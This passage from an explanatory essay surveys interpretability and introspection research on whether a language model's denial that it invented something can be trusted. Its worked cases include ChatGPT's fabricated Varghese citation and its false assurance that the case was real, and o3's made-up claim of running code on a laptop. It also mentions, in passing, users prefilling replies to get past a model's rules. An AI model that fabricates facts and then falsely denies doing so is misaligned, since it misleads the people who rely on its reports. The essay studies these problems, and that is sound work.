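The version trained on trivia could still rank questions from other tasks better than chance, but its probabilities were often badly off, usually too low. A model can rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives 0.3 to every sum it can do and 0.1 to every sum it can't, its AUC is a perfect 1.0, even though 0.3 is far too low for sums it can do.

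P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. That rise is sensible when the article is genuine. But misleading hints to math problems partly fooled the model, so a fake court opinion in the conversation might also raise its estimate.

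The biggest doubt about P(IK) is whether it measures the model's own knowledge or just how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it could answer and 0.408 on those that only model B could answer. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's P(IK) partly reflected its own knowledge, but the gaps were only 0.055 and 0.068. A general sense of which trivia questions are hard could account for most of the rest of each estimate.

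They also found that replacing one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy, and that even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This may bear on Schwartz's request for cases, since a model with this bias would do badly when a lawyer asks which case supports an argument and no case does.

### Recognising a name

P(IK) comes from extra training, so it doesn't show what an ordinary assistant does when asked about something it knows nothing about. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes such questions. It described the model's activity in terms of features, patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable concept, and estimated which features strengthened or weakened others.

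Operating as a plain text predictor, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". There is no well-known athlete of that name, and guessing a sport is a reasonable way to continue the sentence. As an assistant, the model instead replied that it had no definite record of him. The study describes the difference as follows:

1. A conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. The default is to decline.
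2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen "can't answer".
3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, features specific to that person become active. They activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The "known" features suppress "unknown name" and "can't answer", which lets the features that favour "basketball" determine the reply.

To test this account, the researchers strengthened the "known" features on the question about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the "known answer" features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

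Activating the "unknown name" features, however, was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can go wrong at step 3, because a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model knows the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

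So the model appears to treat recognising a name as a sign that it can answer the question. This works for most questions about Michael Jordan, since people usually ask about things that appear in many texts, but it works badly for citations. A model can be trained on many texts about a person or an area of law without learning who wrote which paper or which court decided which case.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

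The default to decline comes from post-training, but the ability to recognise names seems to predate it. In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this ability in Google's Gemma 2 models by asking them about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if every answer was wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

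They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits each hidden state into a small number of active directions chosen from a very large set. For each direction $j$, they calculated

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of entities in each group for which the direction is active. If a direction is active for 80% of unknown films and 5% of known ones, its score for films is 0.75. They chose the direction whose lowest score across the four types was the highest, which rules out one that works only for films. They also searched for a "known" direction in the same way.

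The "unknown" direction was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine", but not for the originals. It was also active more often for songs released after the models' training data ended.

They found the directions in a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, then tested them in the assistant version. They asked the 2-billion-parameter assistant 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the "unknown" direction to its hidden states made it decline almost every question, while removing the direction from its weights made it decline far less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. Effects were weaker in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. As in the Anthropic study, the changes were large, about twice the size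 of the hidden state.

Ferrando and colleagues also suggest how recognition is connected to recall. Some attention heads move facts from the position of a name to the position where the answer begins, and these heads attend more to known names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced that attention even for a famous name, so the model retrieved less. This may explain why a text predictor would develop such a signal before anyone trains it to admit ignorance, since looking up facts about a name is useless when the model has stored none.

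In the experiment most relevant to denials, Ferrando and colleagues asked the model "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, and had it answer yes or no. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made "yes" less likely for known entities, and adding the "known" direction made it more likely for unknown entities, but they describe the effect on the expression of uncertainty as slight. The "unknown" direction could make the model decline almost every question, but it had much less influence when the question was about the model's knowledge.

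That is a serious problem for anyone trying to check a model by asking it. Suppose Gemma invents a birthplace for an unknown player and the user then asks whether it is sure it knows him. Gemma may have internal information that the name is unfamiliar and still be most likely to answer "yes".

### Predicting errors before and after an answer

Users usually want to know whether a particular answer is right, not just whether the model recognizes a name. In an early study, *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) found that the hidden states of Llama models differ between genuine and fabricated answers. Ferrando and colleagues looked for an earlier warning in the hidden states of a small Gemma assistant just before it began to answer. Among questions it answered instead of declining, one direction in these states separated those it went on to get right from those it got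 wrong with an AUC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same direction is active in sentences about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

That is a useful warning, but it would still rank about 27% of such pairs in the wrong order, so it would miss many fabrications.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, combine evidence from the whole depth of a network. They train a probe at each layer to read the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any of its answer, and average the results:

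$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} L_l$$

Here $m$ is the number of layers and $L_l$ is the score from layer $l$, with higher scores indicating a likely error. Among the methods compared, this average had the highest AUC in 23 of the 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks. Learning a separate weight for each layer changed the AUC by at most 0.72 percentage points.

Only six of those 24 combinations involve errors in a model's own answers, though. In the other 18, the prompt contains a statement and the probe classifies it as true or false, as an ordinary truth probe does. The six come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. A probe could do well there partly by learning to recognize such questions. That would help to predict errors, but it wouldn't show that the model had registered its own ignorance.

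In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) worked with answers supplied to the model. They used 50 multiple-choice questions to fit a mean-difference direction from wrong answers to right ones, then scored new answers with it. On school science questions, they picked the right option 44.4% of the time using the probability Gemma 2 2B gave each answer, and 66.5% of the time using the direction. When they judged answers individually as right or wrong, the direction had an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability.

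They also tried the direction from a question with no answer to the same question with the right answer. It was much more consistent across questions, but it picked the right option only 27.6% of the time in Gemma. It had captured how the hidden state changes when any answer follows a question, which shows that a very consistent direction can be nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

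It is less clear how far correctness directions apply to new tasks. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Hadas Orgad and others found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that probes work across similar tasks but fail on different ones, and so concluded that models have several notions of truthfulness. Armstrong's team offers a geometric explanation. In two of the models, the directions for science questions, high-school biology and TruthfulQA were almost at right angles to one another, and a direction fitted to science questions didn't work on TruthfulQA.

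This can't be the whole explanation, because the direction for science questions also improved results on related school and university subjects, even though the science and biology directions were nearly at right angles too. Whatever the reason, a probe fitted to trivia or science may not show whether a model has invented a legal citation.

### Correctness or the model's own verdict

Even a probe that predicts errors may be detecting only whether the model endorses an answer, not whether the answer is correct. A model usually endorses its right answers more often than its wrong ones, so a probe that detects endorsement will look like one that detects correctness.

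Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and endorses 90 of them, and gives 100 wrong answers and endorses 30. A probe that detects only endorsement would predict correctness with an AUC of 0.80. But among the 10 right answers the model rejects and the 30 wrong answers it endorses, the same probe would rank every wrong answer above every right one.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) ran this test on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematical problems and questions about film actors, with eight attempts at each. Lu kept only the questions that got both right and wrong answers, and picked one of each per question. Lu then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and discarded judgements that were not confident either way. Lu took the hidden states from the end of the answer, before the model received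 the question about its belief.

Lu first fitted a mean-difference probe to the right and wrong answers, with no information about what the model believed. Where correctness and belief disagreed, the probe's scores followed the model's belief. When the probe was trained on one subject and tested on the other, its AUC for ranking endorsed errors above rejected right answers ranged from 0.567 to 0.874 across all eight combinations of model and subject.

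Lu then separated the two influences. If $\mu_{11}$ is the average hidden state for right answers that the model endorses, $\mu_{10}$ for right answers it rejects, $\mu_{01}$ for wrong answers it endorses and $\mu_{00}$ for wrong answers it rejects, the directions are

$$W_{\text{belief}} = \frac{(\mu_{11} - \mu_{10}) + (\mu_{01} - \mu_{00})}{2}, \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(\mu_{11} - \mu_{01}) + (\mu_{10} - \mu_{00})}{2}$$

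Each direction captures the effect of one factor, averaged over the other. When Lu tested them on the other subject, again using only cases of disagreement, the belief direction predicted the model's verdict with AUCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction was worse than chance at predicting which answers were right, with AUCs from 0.167 to 0.441. The gap remained after Lu adjusted for the length and probability of the answers.

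This is strong evidence against treating a correctness probe as a detector of facts that the model encodes but doesn't report. Such probes may still be useful, because most answers involve no disagreement, and the model's verdict is then a good guide to correctness. Lu studied only confident judgements on questions where the model's answers varied, and the results don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. Lu also tested simple directions based on averages, so a more complex probe, or one fitted to a single subject, might still detect correctness. Lu didn't alter the hidden states, so it is unknown whether the model's verdict depends on the direction that predicts it.

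Correctness and the model's verdict disagree when a model falsely denies making up a citation and would confidently repeat that denial. The citation is wrong, but the model endorses it. A probe that follows the model's verdict would score the citation as correct and so appear to confirm the denial, when it would only be detecting the same verdict earlier. *HalluTracer* uses hidden states from before the model has given an answer, so Lu's result doesn't apply to it directly, but its tests don't separate correctness from what the model would later endorse either.

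### Fabrications with and without a warning

A made-up fact about an obscure person probably looks different inside a model from a made-up fact about a famous one. With "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, Gemma's "unknown" direction is active and the heads that retrieve facts attend less to the name. If the model answers anyway, a probe can often detect this signal. With Karpathy, the "known" features are partly active and suppress the signal, so a made-up answer starts in much the same way as a correct answer about a familiar person.

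Some fabrications may be even harder to distinguish from recall. Lu cites Cheang and colleagues (2026), who found that certain factual errors share their internal geometry with successful recall. This could happen when a model follows real associations to a wrong answer, for example from Karpathy to deep learning to a famous paper on deep learning. If a user asked such a model whether it had made the answer up, it might have very little evidence for judging.

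The Varghese citation could belong to either group. The case name was new, but China Southern Airlines, the judges and the Montreal Convention had probably all appeared in ChatGPT's training data. By the time Schwartz asked whether the case was real, the conversation also contained a detailed opinion that ChatGPT had invented. The rodeo example shows that supporting text can raise a model's estimate of what it knows, and the invented opinion may have had that effect here.

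Researchers could test this by asking a model about an invented case in a fresh conversation, then again after a long exchange that treats the case as real, and measuring the "unknown" direction each time. If the signal is strong in the fresh conversation and weak in the long one, the model's own fabrications would be making the case familiar. Even then, attention would give the model access to any warning in the hidden states from when it invented the case.

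## Whether a self-report depends on the state it describes

A signal in a model's hidden states that it is making something up helps the person asking only if the model's answer depends on that signal. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" is correct when the tank is full, but the driver learns nothing from it because it would also read "full" if the tank were empty. A model's denial could likewise be true but uninformative, if the model would have denied making things up either way.

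### Four criteria for introspection

Introspection means reporting on an internal state in a way that depends causally on that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for introspection, and a model's claim "I did not make that up" can fail any of them.

The report must be accurate. ChatGPT's assurance that Varghese was a real case already fails here.

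It must also be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. Lindsey's example of an ungrounded report is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to. A true denial can be ungrounded in the same way. If $S$ is the model's internal trace of how it arrived at a claim, grounding requires something like

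$$P(\text{denial} \mid do(S = \text{recalled})) > P(\text{denial} \mid do(S = \text{guessed})),$$

where $do$ means that an experimenter sets the trace directly and leaves the text alone. Suppose a model denies fabrication 95% of the time whichever way the experimenter sets the trace. If 90% of its citations are genuine, most of its denials will be true, but none of them will be grounded. Comparing its answers about genuine and invented citations wouldn't settle the matter, because the citations also differ in wording and the model could be reacting to the words.

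Internality means that the state has to influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already produced. ChatGPT could have reread its Varghese citation, noticed that one of the three judges sits on a different court, and concluded that the case was probably fake. That would have been useful, but any lawyer could have done the same using only the transcript. The criterion doesn't require memory in the ordinary sense. A fresh copy of ChatGPT rebuilds the same hidden states as it reads the transcript, including those from just before the citation, so it is as well placed to introspect on the guess as the copy that made it.

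Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before or while reporting it. Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love". When they ask what it is thinking about, it begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is accurate, but the model hadn't represented what it was thinking about until the sentence was complete. Uncertainty about a citation could similarly make a model slightly less likely to answer "yes", even if the model never represented that it had guessed. Lindsey doesn't demonstrate this criterion directly, and relies on questions that a model can't answer just by outputting the concept.

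### Injected concepts

Conversation alone can't show whether a model is introspecting or imitating introspection well, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. Lindsey therefore put a known state into Anthropic's Claude models and checked whether their reports reflected that state.

To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's hidden states on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to one layer while the model processed a prompt explaining that researchers can inject thoughts and asking whether it detected one. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before using the concept's word. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by writing about bread and then inferring the injection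 from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no injection, none of the production versions of Claude claimed to detect one. The injections might simply have made the models say yes more often, so Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. He found no increase in "yes" answers at the strength used in the main experiment.

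Given these figures, a "yes" from Opus 4.1 is much more informative than a "no". If every failure were a plain denial, 100 trials with an injection and 100 without would produce 180 denials, 80 of them false. In one actual failure, an injection of "ocean" influenced the wording of the false denial: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The explanation in the prompt also helped. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. Models with only pretraining did no better than their false alarms would predict, so post-training seems to matter for eliciting these reports. The experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rates may differ in newer models.

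*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two criticisms of this line of work. Hahami and others (2025) found that answers to a simple question about whether something has changed partly reflect a general shift towards "yes", although this objection did not hold for a harder version of the task. Singh and others (2026) argue that the results are consistent with a general detector of anything unusual. Lindsey also considers such a detector a possible mechanism, and Zou and colleagues argue that using one can still count as introspection if the report meets the other criteria.

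The second criticism is more serious for denials of fabrication than for the original experiment. An injected pattern is foreign to the conversation, but an invented citation comes from the model's ordinary operation. A detector that responds to injected patterns could therefore easily miss invented citations.

### Words put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model whether it made something up. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated answer such as "bread" into their replies, a technique called prefilling. Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

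Lindsey then injected the pattern for "bread" into the hidden states for the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The visible text was unchanged, but Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. It sometimes claimed it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

Two controls help explain this result, and neither produced a similar effect. In one, Lindsey injected the pattern for a different word, which shows that a disturbance alone was not enough. In the other, Lindsey injected "bread" during the follow-up question, too late for it to look like an earlier plan. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most clearly, and many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

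So a model's answer about the origin of a word can depend on its hidden states from before the word appeared. A trustworthy denial of fabrication would need that kind of dependence. But the altered answers were false, because Lindsey had chosen the word, so a grounded report can still be wrong when the state it relies on is misleading.

The experiment also doesn't test fabrication. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word in the text with what its earlier states predicted, which would help it disown words that somebody else wrote. But ChatGPT wrote the Varghese citation itself, so the citation would probably pass this check. The model could use the mechanism correctly and still deny that it had made anything up.

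A more sensitive check might work better. If ChatGPT was guessing when it wrote "925", then even that number was unlikely, and a model that tracks likelihood could detect this. But there is less reason for such a check to develop. Users often prefill replies to get around a model's rules, so developers train models to detect words that are out of character, and a plausible volume number is not out of character for a legal assistant.

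### Taking an answer back

Models also fabricate without any injection. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied what makes three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters withdraw their own ordinary errors. They asked, for example, for a politician born in New York City, and a model might answer "Hillary Clinton". They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately, for example by giving Clinton's correct birthplace. Then they put the answer back into the conversation and let the model continue, to see whether it would retract the answer without being challenged.

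The models rarely withdrew their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 25.8% of its wrong answers to questions of this kind and 14.8% of those to questions about the children of lesser-known parents. The other two models withdrew less than 14% on the first set and less than 3% on the second. When the models did withdraw an answer, it was usually wrong.

Yang and Jia considered two explanations for why a model doesn't retract a wrong answer. It might treat the answer as correct at that moment, even though it says otherwise when asked separately, or it might register the error and not report it. To distinguish these, they trained a probe on correct and incorrect answers to trivia and science questions, then applied it to the hidden states just after each model's answer. The probe predicted poorly whether the answer was right, but it predicted much better whether the model would retract it. They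 conclude that the models failed to retract because they momentarily believed their own errors. This fits Lu's finding that probes trained on correctness tend to follow the model's own judgment.

They also changed the belief by adding or subtracting a mean-difference direction at the answer's last token. Pushing the belief towards "wrong" made all three models take back over 70% of their answers, while pushing it towards "right" made them take back almost none.

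Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. Llama normally stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to the first kind of question. It stopped after 99% of them when the researchers pushed it towards "right" and after 0.2% when they pushed it towards "wrong". When it kept writing, it tended to add details such as a birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect a conflict with its answer. To test whether stopping explained the whole effect, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer to make the model continue. This alone raised the share of wrong answers it withdrew from 26% to 57%, although it didn't help with the questions about parents. Pushing towards "wrong" raised the share further, to 97%, but about half the answers the model then withdrew were correct.

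That last figure shows that the push lowers the model's confidence in an answer whether or not the answer is correct. A retraction can therefore depend closely on an internal belief and still be mistaken, and a failure to retract can be a mistake rather than a lie, even when the model gets the matter right in another conversation.

Yang and Jia studied unprompted corrections, so their results don't show how the same models would answer a direct question about fabrication. They also measured belief about whether a claim is correct, while a denial of fabrication is partly about where the claim came from. A model that briefly believed an invented case was real could report that belief truthfully without reliably reporting how the belief arose.

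### Addition and grammar

Models often describe their own methods wrongly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two small numbers, such as 36 and 59, along parallel paths, one that estimates the approximate size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is how people add on paper, and the model could have learned the explanation from any textbook. o3's story about running Python on a laptop likewise describes something people do, but we can tell it is false without examining o3's internals.

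A model might describe a method wrongly because the method is complicated. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested something simpler, which is whether models can report which of two sentences they find more probable. Experimenters can read this preference directly:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

If a model assigns "The cats sleep" a log probability of −10 and "The cats sleeps" one of −13, the difference is 3 in favour of the first. Song and colleagues also asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated the same kind of difference from the probabilities of its two possible answers. They call this second difference ΔMeta.

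A correlation between the two measures is not enough to show introspection, because most models prefer grammatical sentences and can also identify them when asked. Song and colleagues therefore compared models with one another. If model A introspects, its answers should match its own preferences better than they match model B's, even when B is almost identical. Their 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, included some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

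The models did well on grammar in both their answers and their sentence preferences, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own preferences was weak, never exceeding 0.25. A model's answers predicted another model's preferences better when the two models were similar, and a model had no extra advantage in predicting its own. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result, including for nonsense texts that had no correct answer to agree on.

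So a model can talk sensibly about language without drawing on the probabilities that govern its own writing. This matters for invented citations because the spread of those probabilities is one of the most likely signs of a guess. If models can't report which of two sentences they are more likely to write, there is less reason to expect them to report that "925" was one of many candidates. Song and colleagues note that their result is null and that larger commercial models might do better.

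### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They asked models how they would reply to hypothetical prompts. For example, they might give a model the start of a list of animals and ask for the second letter of the word it would write next, without letting it write the word first. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own replies and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama, then tested both on new kinds of prompt.

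Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o likewise predicted its own behaviour more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More training data did not close the gap in predicting Llama, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This is evidence of grounding, because the predictions partly followed a change that the training had never described to the model.

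Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity between models. A model is always most similar to itself, so it might predict itself better than a different model does because of that similarity, just as it would predict a closely related model well. Lindsey accepts that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, but calls it self-modelling rather than introspection, because a model can learn how it tends to behave without examining any current state. Unlike Song and colleagues, Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves. Before that training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

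The advantage also disappeared on a task that resembles Schwartz's questions. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama predicted its own response correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's response correctly 76.5% of the time. Another model seems able to learn Llama's tendency to give in when challenged just as well as Llama can.

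### The parts that produce a report

These behavioural studies don't show what happens between an internal state and the report. Zou and colleagues looked for the components involved, using a task that gives the model almost no room to embellish. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. They inject a concept at one of the tokens or at none, and the model must answer with the affected token's label or "none". They take the most probable allowed answer at the first output position, before the model has written anything it could use as a clue.

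| Model | Right position, with an injection | False alarms, with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

Guessing among ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The rates in the table are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and the rates varied a lot from one way to another. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama raised a false alarm in 87% of clean trials. Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the success rates are higher than they would be for random concepts.

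The researchers found two groups of attention heads. The 32 "gate" heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports any change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers gave the gate heads the outputs they would have had without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the location. When they made the router heads attend to a different token, the model usually named that token instead, though less reliably in Gemma.

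This is a small-scale example of a false denial by a model that contains the relevant information. One part of the network contains the location, but another part suppresses the report. If something similar happens with fabrication, a model could get better at recognizing invented claims and still falsely deny making them, because that recognition might not affect its answer. No one has shown that these heads are involved in answers about citations.

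In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked instead at what happens when a model learns a preference. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters with randomly generated tastes. For example, a character named Gregor Samsa might weigh noise against price when choosing a washing machine. The training data contained only the choices, not descriptions of the tastes. They then worked out the preference weights implied by the model's choices ($\hat p$), asked the model in a separate conversation to state the weights ($\tilde p$), and measured the correlation between the two.

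After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended tastes but only about 0.25 with its self-description. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model came to describe itself accurately without any training on descriptions, but much later than it learned to choose well. For most of this period, it would have given a misleading account of a task it performed well.

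The researchers suspected that the learned preference had moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could access it. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter version, which had never learned to describe its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its descriptions became much more accurate.

They also built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they described those choices. For each model, they estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to describing, then compared the two patterns. The similarity between the patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38, while in the inaccurate models, choosing relied most on layer 49.

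This could eventually let researchers check a self-report without knowing whether its content is true. But Atkinson and colleagues started every accurate model from the 3,000-step version and every inaccurate one from the 1,000-step version, so some of the difference might come from the longer training itself. The method has also only been tested with artificial preferences.

### Accurate reports that bypass the state

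Training models to describe their own states correctly can fail to solve the problem. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report signals that researchers can measure exactly, such as how active a single neuron was at a given word. On ordinary text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value while the model was running, the reports for most neurons in later layers no longer tracked the true values.

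In causal bypass, a model reports a state accurately without using that state to produce the report. Suppose a neuron is usually active on legal words. A model can learn to report a high value whenever the text contains "court", and it will usually be right. The report meets the accuracy criterion but not the grounding criterion, because it doesn't depend on the neuron, and no number of tests on ordinary text would reveal the difference.

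Their remedy is to change the signal during training as well and reward the model for reporting the changed value. The training minimises

$$\text{loss} = w E_{\text{natural}} + (1-w) E_{\text{inserted}} + \beta D,$$

where $E_{\text{natural}}$ is the error in reporting natural values, $E_{\text{inserted}}$ is the error in reporting values that the researchers have inserted, and $w$ sets the balance between them. $D$ measures how far the model's predictions of ordinary text have drifted from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that drift. A model that guesses from the word "court" now gets a large error whenever the inserted value differs from the usual one, so it has to learn to read the neuron.

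This removed most of the bypass in Llama 3.2 1B and kept the reports on natural values accurate. The advantage over ordinary training was larger on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text, where the usual associations between words and neurons are less reliable. But a model trained on some neurons or layers could not report on others. The main results also come from models with only 1 or 2 billion parameters, and a neuron's activity is much easier to define and replace than whatever distinguishes a recalled court case from an invented one.

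A model that learns to admit fabrication could take the same shortcut, learning that citations to obscure airline cases are often fake and expressing doubt about all of them. Its users would be better off than Schwartz was, but the model would still confirm an invented case on a subject where its citations are usually sound. An experimenter could check for this by changing the model's internal signs that a citation is familiar while leaving the citation itself alone. If the admission didn't change, the model would be relying on the topic.

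### What the report is about

A report that passes such a test may still not mean what it appears to mean. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) proposes two conditions that a machine's statement must meet before it counts as evidence for what it says about the machine. The statement must be about the machine that produces it (reference), and it must be causally connected to the state it reports (causation).

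Šekrst traced where the phrases used to deny consciousness came from in two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used for post-training. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, most of the trained self-description disappeared. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious, because neither depends on the state it mentions.

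The study concerned consciousness and used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, so it doesn't show where "I did not make that up" comes from in a commercial assistant. It does show that training data can fully explain a confident denial. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo model to write its own diary, it described a typical human day, so the "I" in the diary did not refer to the model. The "I" in o3's account of its laptop may likewise have been a programmer's voice rather than a reference to o3.

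Separating the two conditions suggests an objection to the injection experiments. Changing a pattern that comes before a report can show that the pattern helps cause the report, but not that the report is about the pattern. Similarly, pulling the wire behind a fuel gauge moves the needle, but the gauge doesn't measure pulling. When injecting "bread" made Claude say it had meant the word, the injection may have altered an intention, or it may only have made the prefilled answer look more natural for the character Claude was playing. Lindsey's controls count against the crudest version of this objection, since both the content and the timing of the injection mattered, but Lindsey leaves open how far a model ties such states to the assistant character in particular.

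The objection that a model's "I" may not refer to anything has more force against claims about consciousness than against denials of fabrication. For a lawyer who wants to know whether a case exists, it would be enough if inventing a case made the model less likely to deny having done so, for whatever internal reason.

A model may also use states that it can't report. Zou and colleagues cite Gurnee and others (2026), who characterise which internal representations a model can put into words. If the trace of a guess isn't among them, rephrasing the question won't make the model report it, although a probe might still find it. Gemma's "unknown" direction may be a partial example, since Ferrando and colleagues found that it affected the model's refusals far more than its answers about what it knew.

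## How much a denial tells us about accuracy

Most users can't see a model's hidden states, but they can treat its answer as evidence, as a doctor treats a test result. A negative result means little unless the doctor knows how often healthy people test negative and how often sick people do. To judge a denial, a user needs to know how often the model denies making things up when the content is genuine and how often it does when it invented the content.

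### The likelihood ratio

Dividing one rate by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the denial:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{invented})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the denial is worthless as evidence. To apply a ratio, express the initial estimate as odds and multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{denial})}{P(\text{invented} \mid \text{denial})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{invented})} \times LR$$

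Suppose a model has given 1,000 references, of which 800 are real (all numbers here are illustrative). When asked about each one, it denies fabrication for 98% of the real references and 90% of the invented ones. That makes 784 true denials and 180 false ones. A denial therefore raises the probability that a reference is real only from 0.80 to 784/964, or about 0.81, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.09.

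Now suppose the model denies fabrication for only 30% of the invented references. Its behaviour on real references is unchanged, so it still gives 784 true denials, but it gives only 60 false ones, and the probability that a denial is true rises to about 0.93. A user who has checked a dozen denials and found them all true has therefore learned little about how much evidence the next one provides, because most of the references were real anyway.

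A model whose denials are nearly worthless can still give useful admissions, at least when nobody is pushing it to confess. In the original example, the model admits to inventing 20 of the invented references and, wrongly, 16 of the real ones. An admission therefore raises the probability that a reference is fabricated from 0.20 to 0.56.

A denial can also be informative without being causally grounded, for instance if the model hesitates over every citation to an obscure airline case. But a lawyer who already distrusts such citations learns nothing from the hesitation. She needs the rates for references that look equally plausible to her.

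### How often the content is invented to begin with

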